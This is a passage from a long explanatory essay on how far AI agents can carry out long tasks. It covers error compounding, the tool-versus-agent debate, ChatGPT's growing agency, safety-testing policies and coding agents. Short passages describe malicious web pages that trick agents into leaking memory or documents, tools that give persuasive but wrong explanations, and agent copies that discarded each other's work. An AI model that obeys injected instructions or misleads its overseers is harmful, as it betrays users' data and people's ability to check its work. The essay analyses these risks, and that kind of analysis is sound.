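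A larger model and more computation per answer had therefore both lengthened the task that models could finish. Neither upgrade involved targeted training on dictionary sums, which the researchers had generated themselves. The same is not true of arithmetic, because developers do reward models for correct mathematics.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant, but in the dictionary experiment it fell as the task went on. It fell even though Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, so an early mistake didn't count against every later turn.

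Accuracy might have fallen because the conversation had become too long, or because of the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, models with over 200 billion weights were still nearly perfect. The more errors it contained, the more new ones the models made, and being larger did not prevent this. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A likely cause is that models are trained to continue text, so they tend to continue a page of wrong sums with another wrong sum.

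Thinking removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were about as accurate in turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their training had rewarded correct answers and not just likely continuations, and they appeared to work out each turn without using their earlier answers. Telling models to recheck their previous total was much less effective. The Gemma models improved at first but filled their context windows sooner, and the Qwen3 models sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

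Even with thinking, a step can become harder because it belongs to a longer task. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B chains of small calculations in which each result fed into the next. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b showed a larger drop when its task grew from 48 steps to 96. Estimates that use step accuracy from short tasks in the formula will therefore tend to overstate how long a task the model can finish.

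Predictions about long tasks can also be too pessimistic. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) describes a test in which the larger gpt-oss-120b had to compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a piece of text, through 196 tool calls, copying four large numbers correctly from each stage to the next. A step accuracy of 99% would give a 14% chance of success, but 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were right, which implies a step accuracy of about 99.75%. Another 71 runs produced no answer, including some that the researchers had aborted. Success collapsed if the scaffolding, the software around the model, deleted its earlier reasoning between calls, even though the model's weights were the same.

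### What repair does to the formula

The assumption that matters most in practice is that models never fix their mistakes. Suppose a model errs once in 100 steps but learns to catch nine out of ten errors before they do any harm. Its effective error rate falls to one in 1,000, and the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693, the same gain it would get from making a tenth as many errors.

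Software can also correct a model's errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves. For each move, their program started afresh, gave the model only the information it needed, and asked repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one possible wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the error rate falls from one in 100 to about one in a million. The program completed the puzzle without a mistake, using a fairly small non-reasoning model.

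Few jobs divide so neatly, and agents are much worse at recovering from mistakes in ordinary ones. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), annotators marked every step of 2,620 agent runs as correct or incorrect. Agents writing software often missed their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because error messages and failed tests exposed them. Agents operating a computer through its screen more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested such agents by restarting them from the point where they had previously gone wrong. Without hints, GPT-5.5 recovered in 21.7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 23.7%.

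Newer models have a similar weakness. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival-game test, most models eventually recovered from explicit errors but forgot details that nothing reminded them of. One task was to complete a building and then fit a lock to its door. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked until the progress counter reached 37 out of 37, then moved on to something else without fitting the lock.

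### A few hard steps

Voting works only if the model is usually right. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried a similar method on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces, but it stalled. The models almost never erred on most moves, but in the larger puzzles o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time on a few moves. They kept giving the same wrong answer on those moves, so extra votes only confirmed it. When o4-mini planned eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, it solved puzzles of 195 moves, whereas it had failed beyond 143 when working strictly one move at a time. Different models also got stuck on largely different moves.

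Average step accuracy can hide this problem. In a 100-step job, a model might get each of 99 steps right 99.9% of the time but the remaining step right only 5% of the time. It would then finish the job less than 5% of the time. If an upgrade makes the hard step as reliable as the others, the success rate rises to about 90%, although average step accuracy rises by less than one percentage point. The formula alone predicts smooth growth in the length of tasks a model can finish, but a particular job can become possible quite suddenly when some steps are much harder than others.

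### Ord's half-life model

Real jobs rarely have a known number of steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord instead measured tasks by how long they would take a person. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, with a half-life equal to the length of task that it completes half the time. This is the same formula with minutes in place of steps, so doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time should complete two-hour tasks a quarter of the time.

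Under this model, high reliability requires much shorter tasks. The length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time is about a third of its half-life, and for 99% it is about a seventieth. Ord compared the first figure with data from METR, a research organisation that measures agents' time horizons. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 59-minute tasks 50% of the time and 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, a ratio of about a quarter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper, reports 80% horizons that are a quarter to a sixth of the 50% ones, somewhat shorter than a constant failure rate predicts.

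In February 2026, Ord dropped his assumption that a model's failure rate stays constant during a task. A reanalysis of METR's data had let the rate vary, and a falling rate fit best for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted this result and noted that the pattern of decline had changed little from older models to newer ones. Progress had come from a lower failure rate throughout the task. This fits the argument of Sinha and colleagues quite well, since a uniformly lower failure rate is the continuous version of a higher per-step accuracy, p.

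However, the failure rate may only appear to fall, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The agent will complete about 45% of one-hour tasks. The squaring rule predicts 20% for two-hour tasks, but the true figure is about 35%, because nearly all the successes are on easy tasks. The failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao has since proved that METR's success curves cannot rule it out. Zhao also studied repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling rate, and signs of a rising one for some of the strongest models. But that reading assumes that the early part of a long task is as easy as a short task, which was false in Zhao's experiments. Nobody yet knows whether agents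 become more or less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

### Long tasks in late 2026

The models in the dictionary experiment are now more than a year old. *ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang et al., 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both released in September 2026. One task was to write a program that animates a chain-reaction machine with 4 to 13 stages. For example, a ball might roll down a ramp, topple some dominoes and tip a seesaw. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored each stage from 0 to 10 on whether it moved properly and set off the next one, and the researchers averaged the scores.

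Scores fell as stages were added. GPT-6 Astra on its own, and Fable 5.1 working inside Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, scored only about a fifth as much on 13-stage machines as on the shortest ones. GPT-6 Astra inside OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, lost the least. Across all lengths it averaged 5.25, compared with 2.47 for the same model without the agent software, so here too an upgrade around the model made a large difference. (The comparison may flatter it a little, because the researchers had used the same combination to assemble the reference animations.)

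The formula p^H alone does not explain this decline. Every stage that works counts toward the average, so if each stage had the same independent chance of success, the average would stay the same regardless of the machine's length. Either later stages fail because earlier ones do, as when a ball misses the second ramp and never reaches the third, or every stage becomes harder to build in a longer machine. Both would violate the formula's assumptions in a way that hurts long tasks.

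### Longer work and new skills

The formula explains how a model can apply a skill it already has to longer tasks. An assistant that could already make any single bookkeeping entry correctly may become able to make a month's worth of entries, without anyone having trained it for the longer job.

A small gain per step cannot explain a skill that was missing altogether. If the model always fails one step of a job, it cannot finish the job, however reliable it is on the other steps. GPT-3 could almost never turn a reversed word the right way round, so improving its other skills would not have let it finish a job that required this. A new skill has to come from somewhere else, such as targeted training or the kind of abrupt change in attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues observed.

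Planning is a large part of what the dictionary experiment left out. Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. The annotated runs in *Locating Hidden Failures* support this, since the mistakes that started a failure were mostly errors of reasoning and planning. Models also don't automatically get better at noticing such mistakes as they get better at the work. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, success on tasks started from scratch rose from 5% for a weak open model to 85% for GPT-5.5, while the share of errors that models noticed without a hint rose by only 17.5 percentage points, to 38% at most.

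## The proposal to keep AI a tool, and how chatbots became agents

A model that can plan a long task can write down the steps and leave a person to carry them out. A system that works this way is a tool. It returns information or a suggestion, and its user decides what to do. An agent takes the actions itself, using the results of each one to choose the next. Ten years before ChatGPT appeared, researchers were arguing about whether advanced AI should remain a tool, and whether it would. ChatGPT has since changed from a tool into an agent in public, so we can compare their arguments with what happened.

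### Karnofsky's map service

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tools in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which assessed the institute for possible donors. The Singularity Institute was a charity that studied the danger from AI far more intelligent than people. It expected such an AI to pursue some goal relentlessly, so it worked on how to give the AI a goal that people could live with. Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked the safer design of building AI as a tool.

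His example was Google Maps, which plans routes better than he could. It scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic, then displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Nothing in the program depends on which road the user takes, so tricking anyone into taking a particular one would serve no purpose.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps:

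1. Calculate which action would do most to achieve a given aim, based on the available data.
2. In a tool, explain that action to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. In an agent, carry it out.

The first step is the same for a tool and an agent. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can write the second one either way, and Karnofsky believed the steps could be separated in nearly all software. He expected even a very intelligent AI to be extraordinarily useful as a tool, and much safer than as an agent, because people could review its recommendations before acting on them. Since most existing software worked as a tool, he thought we should assume by default that future AI would too.

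He considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore the institute's theories about safe goals, so the remedy was to stop such people from launching unsafe agents. He also allowed tools some autonomy. A tool that needed more data would at first only propose how to collect it. Once one kind of proposal had proved reliable, programmers could let the AI skip human review for proposals of that kind. He meant this as a careful procedure for a limited purpose, but it is also a fair description of how a tool can gradually become an agent.

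### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied the same year. He disputed that software normally gives advice and waits for a person to decide. A computer reallocates its memory automatically, a car adjusts its fuel mixture, and a trading program places orders within microseconds. He argued that we notice the programs that need our input because those are the ones we deal with. In most software, he said, getting human advice takes too much time or effort, or the advice adds too little.

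His other main objection concerned the second step, explaining the action to the user. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a search through billions of continuations. If an AI proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could work out whether the protein would fold as predicted, the user would have to take the answer on trust. Requiring explanations that users understand creates a new problem, because a program that scores well on user satisfaction may have found explanations that are persuasive but wrong.

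This weakens Karnofsky's proposal but doesn't defeat it. Having a person approve each action provides protection only to the extent that the person can judge the action. Most drivers can tell whether a route looks sensible, and they lose little if it isn't. Judging a long computer program is harder, and approval after a quick glance may provide very little protection.

### Drexler's many services

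The engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed a different way to avoid a single powerful agent. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a bounded task. A translation service, for example, finishes its task once it has translated the text it was given. It may need deep knowledge of history or chemistry to translate well, but developers who train it for quality and efficiency have no reason to reward it for using that knowledge on anything else. General ability would come from having many services, including some that develop new ones.

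The services Drexler proposed could include agents with limited tasks, such as driving a car. But he argued that there was little to gain from building one agent with open-ended goals when a collection of services could do the same work.

He conceded that there was "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He called for more research on how to avoid that.

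### Gwern's argument that tools become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued that the tool proposal could not last. The title is figurative; the argument is about the people who build and buy AI, and it has three premises.

**Acting is worth more than advising.** Gwern wrote that people want to arrive at their destination, and directions are only a substitute. People are also slow. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make a decision, making the rest of the process instantaneous only doubles its speed. In general, if the person takes a share *h* of the total time, speeding up the software can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast.

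As upgrades make software faster, the reason to remove human approval becomes stronger, even if the approval step doesn't change. Suppose software takes nine minutes to prepare an order and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time. Once upgrades cut the preparation time to one minute, removing the person saves half.

The person may also stop adding anything. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players left most of the work to the computer and picked among its suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

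Drexler's report contains a good objection to this premise. He agreed that AI would take over what he called tactical decisions, such as steering a missile or trading shares, where speed matters. But a strategic decision unfolds over months or years, so a person has time to choose among options an AI suggests. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also propose excellent options, and even a hurried person can pick one. Gwern conceded that laws, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thought the pressure to adopt them would remain.

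**Learning to choose actions makes a system better at thinking.** Gwern used "action" broadly, to include a program's choice of which data to study and how long to work on a problem. For example, suppose the points on a line are red up to some unknown boundary and blue after it. To locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length, a program that receives the colours of random points needs on the order of a thousand of them. A program that can choose the points needs about ten, because each well-chosen point halves the remaining range.

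DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, is a larger example. It first learned to predict human players' moves, then improved to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in the human games.

This premise has two problems. First, text predictors learned to translate and add from text they didn't choose, so models can gain a great deal of ability without being trained as agents. Gwern himself called reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. Second, training a model through action doesn't have to produce a product that acts. Drexler insisted on separating how developers make a system from what it does in use. AlphaGo learned by playing, but its owners could have sold it as an adviser that only recommends moves. The premise gives developers a reason to train models as agents, but not to let them act on a customer's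 bank account.

**Competition therefore favours agents.** If agents are more useful and more capable, companies and armies that use them will beat those that don't. This premise depends on the other two, and Drexler's distinction limits it too. A firm that leaves its trading to people will lose money to faster rivals, but a firm whose directors choose their own strategy from an AI's suggestions may lose nothing. The premise also holds only if customers want agents and the rules permit them.

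*Tools want to become agents* argues separately that if someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, the best plan may be to use the tool itself as an agent, since it is one of the resources available. The user could decline, but would then have to give up the plan that scored highest.

### ChatGPT from November 2022 to December 2026

In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define an agentic language model as a language model plus a "harness", their word for scaffolding. An assistant can therefore become more of an agent if its maker trains the model to act or connects it to more things. The table separates these two changes for ChatGPT, as far as outsiders can tell them apart.

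| Date | Addition | What the product could newly do | Permission gained | Trained or connected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Text box | Answer questions and write text | None outside the conversation | Trained for conversation |
| March 2023 | Plug-ins, including a web browser and code interpreter | Look things up, run Python programs, use outside services | Read the web and send requests to chosen services | Mainly connected |
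| February 2024 | Memory | Use details from earlier conversations | Keep information about the user | Mainly connected |
| January 2025 | Operator, a separate product | Click, scroll and type on websites | Fill in forms and make purchases | Trained |
| February 2025 | Deep research | Search many pages and write a report with citations | Read only | Trained |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Combine research, website actions, code and files in one task | Act on sites where the user has logged in | Trained |
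| July 2026 | ChatGPT Work | Take on more complex office work | Broader use of the agent across devices | Unclear |
| September 2026 | Dots | Take on continuing responsibilities | Start work without a new request | Unclear |
| November 2026 | ChatGPT Wallet | Pay for purchases | Spend money, with a check each time | Mainly connected |

The original ChatGPT's training data ended in 2021, so it had no information about later events. ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* (2023) described how plug-ins changed that, starting with a small group of users and plug-ins from twelve outside companies, including Expedia, Instacart and OpenTable. OpenAI also supplied its own browser and code interpreter.

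Plug-ins mostly worked by connecting ChatGPT to outside services. In an example from The Decoder, a user asks where to stay in Paris, and ChatGPT sends a request to a hotel booking service and turns the returned data into an answer. OpenAI did not have to train the model separately on every hotel service. But calling a service at the right time and in the right format is also a skill, and in June 2023 OpenAI released models trained specifically for it.

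Search Engine Journal reported at the time that plug-ins could also perform "safe, constrained actions" for users. Yet when OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent more than two years later, its announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), said this was the first time users could ask ChatGPT to take actions on the web. Operator had been buying things on websites since January, and plug-ins had been sending requests to shops before that. The claim is defensible if Operator counts as a separate product and a plug-in's request to a company's server doesn't count as acting on the web. The lack of an agreed date for such a large change suggests that it was gradual.

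Deep research is just as hard to classify. It chose which pages to open next, as an agent does, but it could only read pages and write a report for its user. In Karnofsky's terms it was a tool, since the user decided what to do with the report. It also confirms the gap in Gwern's second premise, because OpenAI trained the model by letting it act and then sold a product that left the consequential actions to people.

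### What OpenAI had to train

In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, three members of the team behind ChatGPT agent explained how they built it. They had noticed that people were giving Operator tasks like "research this trip for me, then book it". Operator could do the booking but was poor at reading long articles, and deep research had the opposite weakness.

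To join the two, the team gave a model a virtual computer with a text browser, a visual browser, a terminal for running commands and an image generator, all sharing the same files. They set it difficult tasks that required these tools and used reinforcement learning to reward it for completing them correctly and efficiently. One team member guessed that this training ran on thousands of virtual computers. The model learned when to use each tool without being told. For example, it learned to search for restaurants in the fast text browser, then switch to the visual one to look at photographs of the food or check for a free table.

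Isa Fulford, one of the three, said they had specifically trained the model for research reports, bookings and purchases, slide decks, spreadsheets and data analysis, which were the main uses OpenAI advertised. So the most visible part of ChatGPT's change into an agent came from targeted training, not simply from adding tools. Plug-ins gave ChatGPT a browser and a way to run code in 2023, but it took two more years and a lot of practice before OpenAI offered a version that could work for half an hour on its own.

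Some uses went beyond what the developers had planned. Casey Chu, another member of the team, had the new agent compile surveys of recent work on ancient DNA, a field too new to have a good reference book. Writing a research report was a trained task, so this extended a planned ability to another subject. Many people also used deep research to search through computer code, which surprised its makers. Code search is a better candidate for an untrained ability, because users discovered it. Picking a date from a calendar on a web page, however, remained strangely difficult, even though the team had trained the model to make bookings.

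Access still made a measurable difference. On SpreadsheetBench, a test of editing real spreadsheets, OpenAI reported these scores:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| o3, an earlier OpenAI model | 23.3% |
| ChatGPT agent | 35.3% |
| ChatGPT agent, able to edit the spreadsheet file directly | 45.5% |
| People | 71.3% |

The first step, from o3 to the agent, added twelve percentage points, but it combined new training with new tools, so we can't credit the whole gain to either one. The last step added ten points by changing how the agent accessed the file.

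### How the tool argument fared

ChatGPT's history supports the premise that users want systems that act. In 2023, OpenAI said people had been asking for plug-ins since ChatGPT's launch, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Offers Plugins For ChatGPT*. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI companies make their systems agentic because their users want it and it makes business sense. Competition also played a part. ETCentric noted that web access let ChatGPT match Microsoft's Bing, which already had it.

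The human's slowness mattered in a slightly different way than in Gwern's trading example. Chu described a task that the agent had worked on for 28 minutes. A ten-second confirmation at the end would add well under 1% to the time, so there would be little reason to remove it. But according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent paused if its user looked away while it was logged in to an email or bank account. A user who has to watch for all 28 minutes saves no time. OpenAI wrote at the launch that it would keep adjusting how much oversight the agent required, to make it more useful while keeping it safe.

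OpenAI also limited what the agent could do. It switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent at launch, because a malicious web page might have tricked it into revealing what it remembered. It also restricted the terminal's internet access and trained the model to refuse bank transfers and to ask before any action with real consequences. In tests, the model asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate, and in every case that involved a financial transaction. The agent was still partly a tool in Karnofsky's sense, since it chose most of its own steps but left the important ones to a person.

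Sixteen months later, agents could pay for purchases. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a system that requires a security check for every purchase and hides the card details from the agent. At first, it was available only through dots, to Pro subscribers in the United States. Building it depended largely on agreements and connections with other companies. OpenAI worked with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and websites had to stop blocking agents by mistake.

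The change in who starts the work may matter more than the payments. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* (2026) described ChatGPT Work as an agent for jobs more complex than a typical chat request. *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work, an AI tool capable of handling workloads* (Hale, 2026) reported that it was available on computers, phones and the web. At the end of September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) announced agents called dots, which could take on ongoing responsibilities. By 2 December, dots were available worldwide on the cheaper Plus plan. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices a price cut on a television its user bought weeks ago, checks whether the shop will refund the difference, and starts the request once the user approves.

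Here the person still approves the last step but no longer comes up with the idea. A map service, by contrast, does nothing until someone asks for a route. This direction was planned, even if nobody could have listed every job that people would find for Dots. In the 2025 interview, more than a year before Dots arrived, Fulford said that users started every agent task at that time, but that in future the agent should do things without being asked.

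Drexler's forecast is more accurate than it may seem. A dot works for its user on limited jobs, and OpenAI has also built narrower products, such as the agents that operate healthcare software introduced in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* (2026). These look more like his bounded services than like a single agent with a goal of its own. But his warning about connected services also applies. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that malicious instructions on a web page could do more harm to ChatGPT agent than to earlier products, because the agent could use more tools at once. Reading private documents and sending messages are each fairly safe alone, but a system that can do both might leak a document.

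### Who counts the small additions?

Capability creep occurs when a series of small additions widens what a product does. It complicates safety testing because a developer may judge each addition too minor to justify a full round of tests. After twenty additions, the product may be very different from the version last tested.

ChatGPT agent did get such an examination. It used a new model, which OpenAI tested for dangerous abilities, and the company decided to apply its strictest safeguards for biology as a precaution. A new model is a more obvious occasion for testing than a new plug-in or a wider permission.

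Anthropic once had an explicit rule for this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments about when more capable models need more testing and protection. The first version, from 2023, required new tests whenever "effective compute", which combines computation with improvements in method, had grown fourfold. It also required them every three months, to catch gains from further training and added tools. The October 2024 version kept the fourfold trigger but called for a full assessment after six months' worth of accumulated further training and other improvements. Anthropic used time because it had no precise way to measure the improvements. This was crude, but nobody had to argue that any single addition was large enough to matter.

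The third version, introduced in February 2026, replaced these triggers with regular reporting. Anthropic now commits to publishing a report on the risks from its models every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it has to discuss how that model affects the latest report. A regular report can cover everything that has changed since the previous one, including tools and permissions. But how closely Anthropic examines those changes depends more on its own judgement than it did under the earlier rule, which required a new assessment after a fixed period.

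The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models, which raises the related question of when a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on those duties. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission gave a rule of thumb that the modified model counts as new, and the company becomes its provider, if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. When the original developer keeps training its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model at a later stage of its life. For the most powerful models, the developer's duty to assess serious risks continues throughout the model's life.

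The one-third test is easy to apply, but it measures how much computation a modification uses, not how much it changes what the model can do. Most of the further training that Davidson and colleagues surveyed would fall far below the threshold, however much it improved the model. Adding tools and permissions requires no training computation, so a company that connected someone else's model to a browser, an email account and a bank card would not have made a new model under this test. The AI Act also regulates complete AI systems, but its most demanding rules for them cover only certain uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. A general assistant that gains one permission at a time may not clearly fall under any of those uses.

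## Coding assistants: from finishing a line to running a computer

Programmers had agents before most ChatGPT users did. Coding assistants began in 2021 as tools that suggested the rest of a line, and by 2025 they could run almost any program on a user's computer. Much of their skill comes from targeted training on code. But people use computers for much more than programming, so an agent that can operate one may have other uses. In November 2025, for example, a coding agent answered a voice message even though nobody had built audio support into it.

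### From suggestions to a working loop

In June 2021, GitHub, which runs a site where programmers store and share code, introduced Copilot (GitHub, 2021). Copilot read the code and comments a programmer had written and suggested the next line or a whole function. GitHub's page for the early version quotes a user who liked choosing from ten suggestions. Copilot was a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it didn't change the code until the programmer accepted a suggestion.

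Copilot used a model called Codex, a name OpenAI later reused for its coding agent. Codex wrote code much better than GPT-3, partly because OpenAI had trained it on far more public source code. So programming was a trained ability from the start. In the later stages, the assistant mainly became able to do more of the work around the code.

| Date | Product | What it added | Who ran the code and dealt with errors |
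|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Copilot | Suggested lines and functions | The programmer |
| 2023 | Copilot Chat | Explained code and proposed fixes on request | The programmer, who could paste an error into the chat |
| October 2024 | Copilot Edits | Changed several files in response to one request | The programmer, after reviewing the changes |
| February 2025 | Copilot agent mode | Ran tests, read the errors and tried again | The assistant, inside the code editor |
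| February 2025 | Claude Code | Worked from the command line | The assistant, using any program its user allowed |

Editing several files at once was useful because changing one function often breaks code elsewhere that depends on it. Running the tests mattered more, because before that an assistant could find out about its mistakes only if the programmer ran the code and reported the error. The annotated agent runs described earlier showed how much coding agents depend on this feedback.

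Claude Code arrived together with a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding* (2025). It works in a loop:

1. The user types a request, such as "find out why the program crashes on empty files".
2. The model writes a command, for example one that searches the code for the function that opens files.
3. Claude Code runs the command, asking the user first unless the user has already allowed it, and adds the result to the model's input.
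4. The model uses that result to write the next command, which might edit a file or run a test.
5. The loop continues until the model writes a reply that contains no command.

The command line lets people operate a computer by typing the names of programs. Programmers use it to install software, convert files, search folders and send data over the internet. OpenAI had to add ChatGPT's plug-ins one at a time, but an agent with a command line can use any program already installed on the machine and can often install what is missing.

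The loop can run for a long time. An OpenAI engineer described a project in which Codex worked for seven hours and went through more than 200 rounds of testing to produce a change of about 500 lines.

People also used these agents for work other than programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent writing documents or analysing data rose from about 10% to 20%. Claude took about ten actions per user message on average. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

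### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the language Zig, and his team kept having to fix memory errors. In ordinary code written in another language, Rust, the compiler would have rejected many of these errors before the program could run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimated that rewriting them by hand would take three engineers about a year.

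In May 2026, Sumner had Claude rewrite Bun in Rust, which took 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains the process in detail. Sumner had an interest in the project's success, since Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and he was using an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Even so, he initially didn't expect the rewrite to work.

Sumner spent about three hours with Claude drawing up rules for turning Zig into Rust, then tried them on three files before moving on to all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and another fixed them. The reviewers saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. Up to about 64 copies worked at once. The first full attempt went wrong within two minutes because several copies shared the same files and some ran commands that set aside or discarded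 the others' work. Sumner banned those commands and started again.

When the agents had finished translating, none of the code worked. They fixed the errors that stopped it from compiling, then the failing tests. Bun's tests were written in a third language, so Sumner could use the same ones on the old and new versions. The tests made more than a million checks on each operating system. Within two days of the first full run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23, and on 14 May all the tests passed.

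The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. It introduced 19 known bugs that the Zig version didn't have, and Sumner's team has since fixed them all. In July, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the Rust version of Bun inside the copy of Claude Code on his own computer, so many people were probably running it by then.

This is weak evidence for an untrained ability, because translating code between languages is an obvious exercise for a developer to train on, and outsiders can't tell how much of it Anthropic did. The rewrite is better evidence for the earlier point about repair, because the reviewers and tests caught most of Claude's many mistakes before they could ruin the project. The new model alone doesn't explain the result, which also depended on new software for coordinating many agents and on Sumner's own decisions.

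Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, had a similar surprise with a much smaller program. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he recalls that agents failed every time he tried to have them convert part of it to Rust. Four or five months later he asked Codex to convert the part to Zig instead, left it running for about six hours, and had to correct only one detail. The comparison isn't exact because he changed the target language. He also hadn't tried in between, so steady improvement would have looked like a jump to him.

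### How long people let an agent work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how much freedom people give agents. Its data covered millions of interactions, some from Claude Code and others from products that customers had built on Anthropic's models. In Claude Code, the researchers timed each turn, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question, or was interrupted by the user.

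The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

The rise was smooth, although Anthropic released new models during this period, including Claude Opus 4.5 in November. If better models were the only cause, the longest turns should have jumped in length after each release. Anthropic concluded that the rise also came from experienced users trusting the agent more and giving it harder tasks, and from continued improvements to the product itself. This suggests a deployment overhang, meaning that the models could already handle more autonomy than their users gave them.

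If so, users can discover a new ability without any change to the model. Someone who lets an agent run for 40 minutes for the first time may find that it can finish a job it could have finished two months earlier.

However, a smooth rise doesn't prove that the models had been capable of the longer work all along. Users may need weeks to find out what a new model can do, so turns could lengthen gradually even after a sudden improvement in the model. Upgrades to Claude Code may also have made longer jobs possible, rather than merely encouraging people to try them. Anthropic reports that among its own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It treats this as further evidence of an overhang, but a more capable agent would explain the figures just as well.

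The trend also became less smooth afterwards. The longest turns became shorter from mid-January, when user numbers were growing quickly, and Latent Space noted that they recovered with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. We would expect a recovery to coincide with a new model if model ability did matter.

Anthropic compares its figures, in which even the longest Claude Code turns lasted well under an hour, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the two aren't directly comparable. METR measures how long the task would take a person, while Anthropic measures how long the agent runs. An agent that finishes five hours of human work in 40 minutes may be using all the ability METR found, so the gap between the figures doesn't by itself show an overhang.

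### The objection about extreme cases

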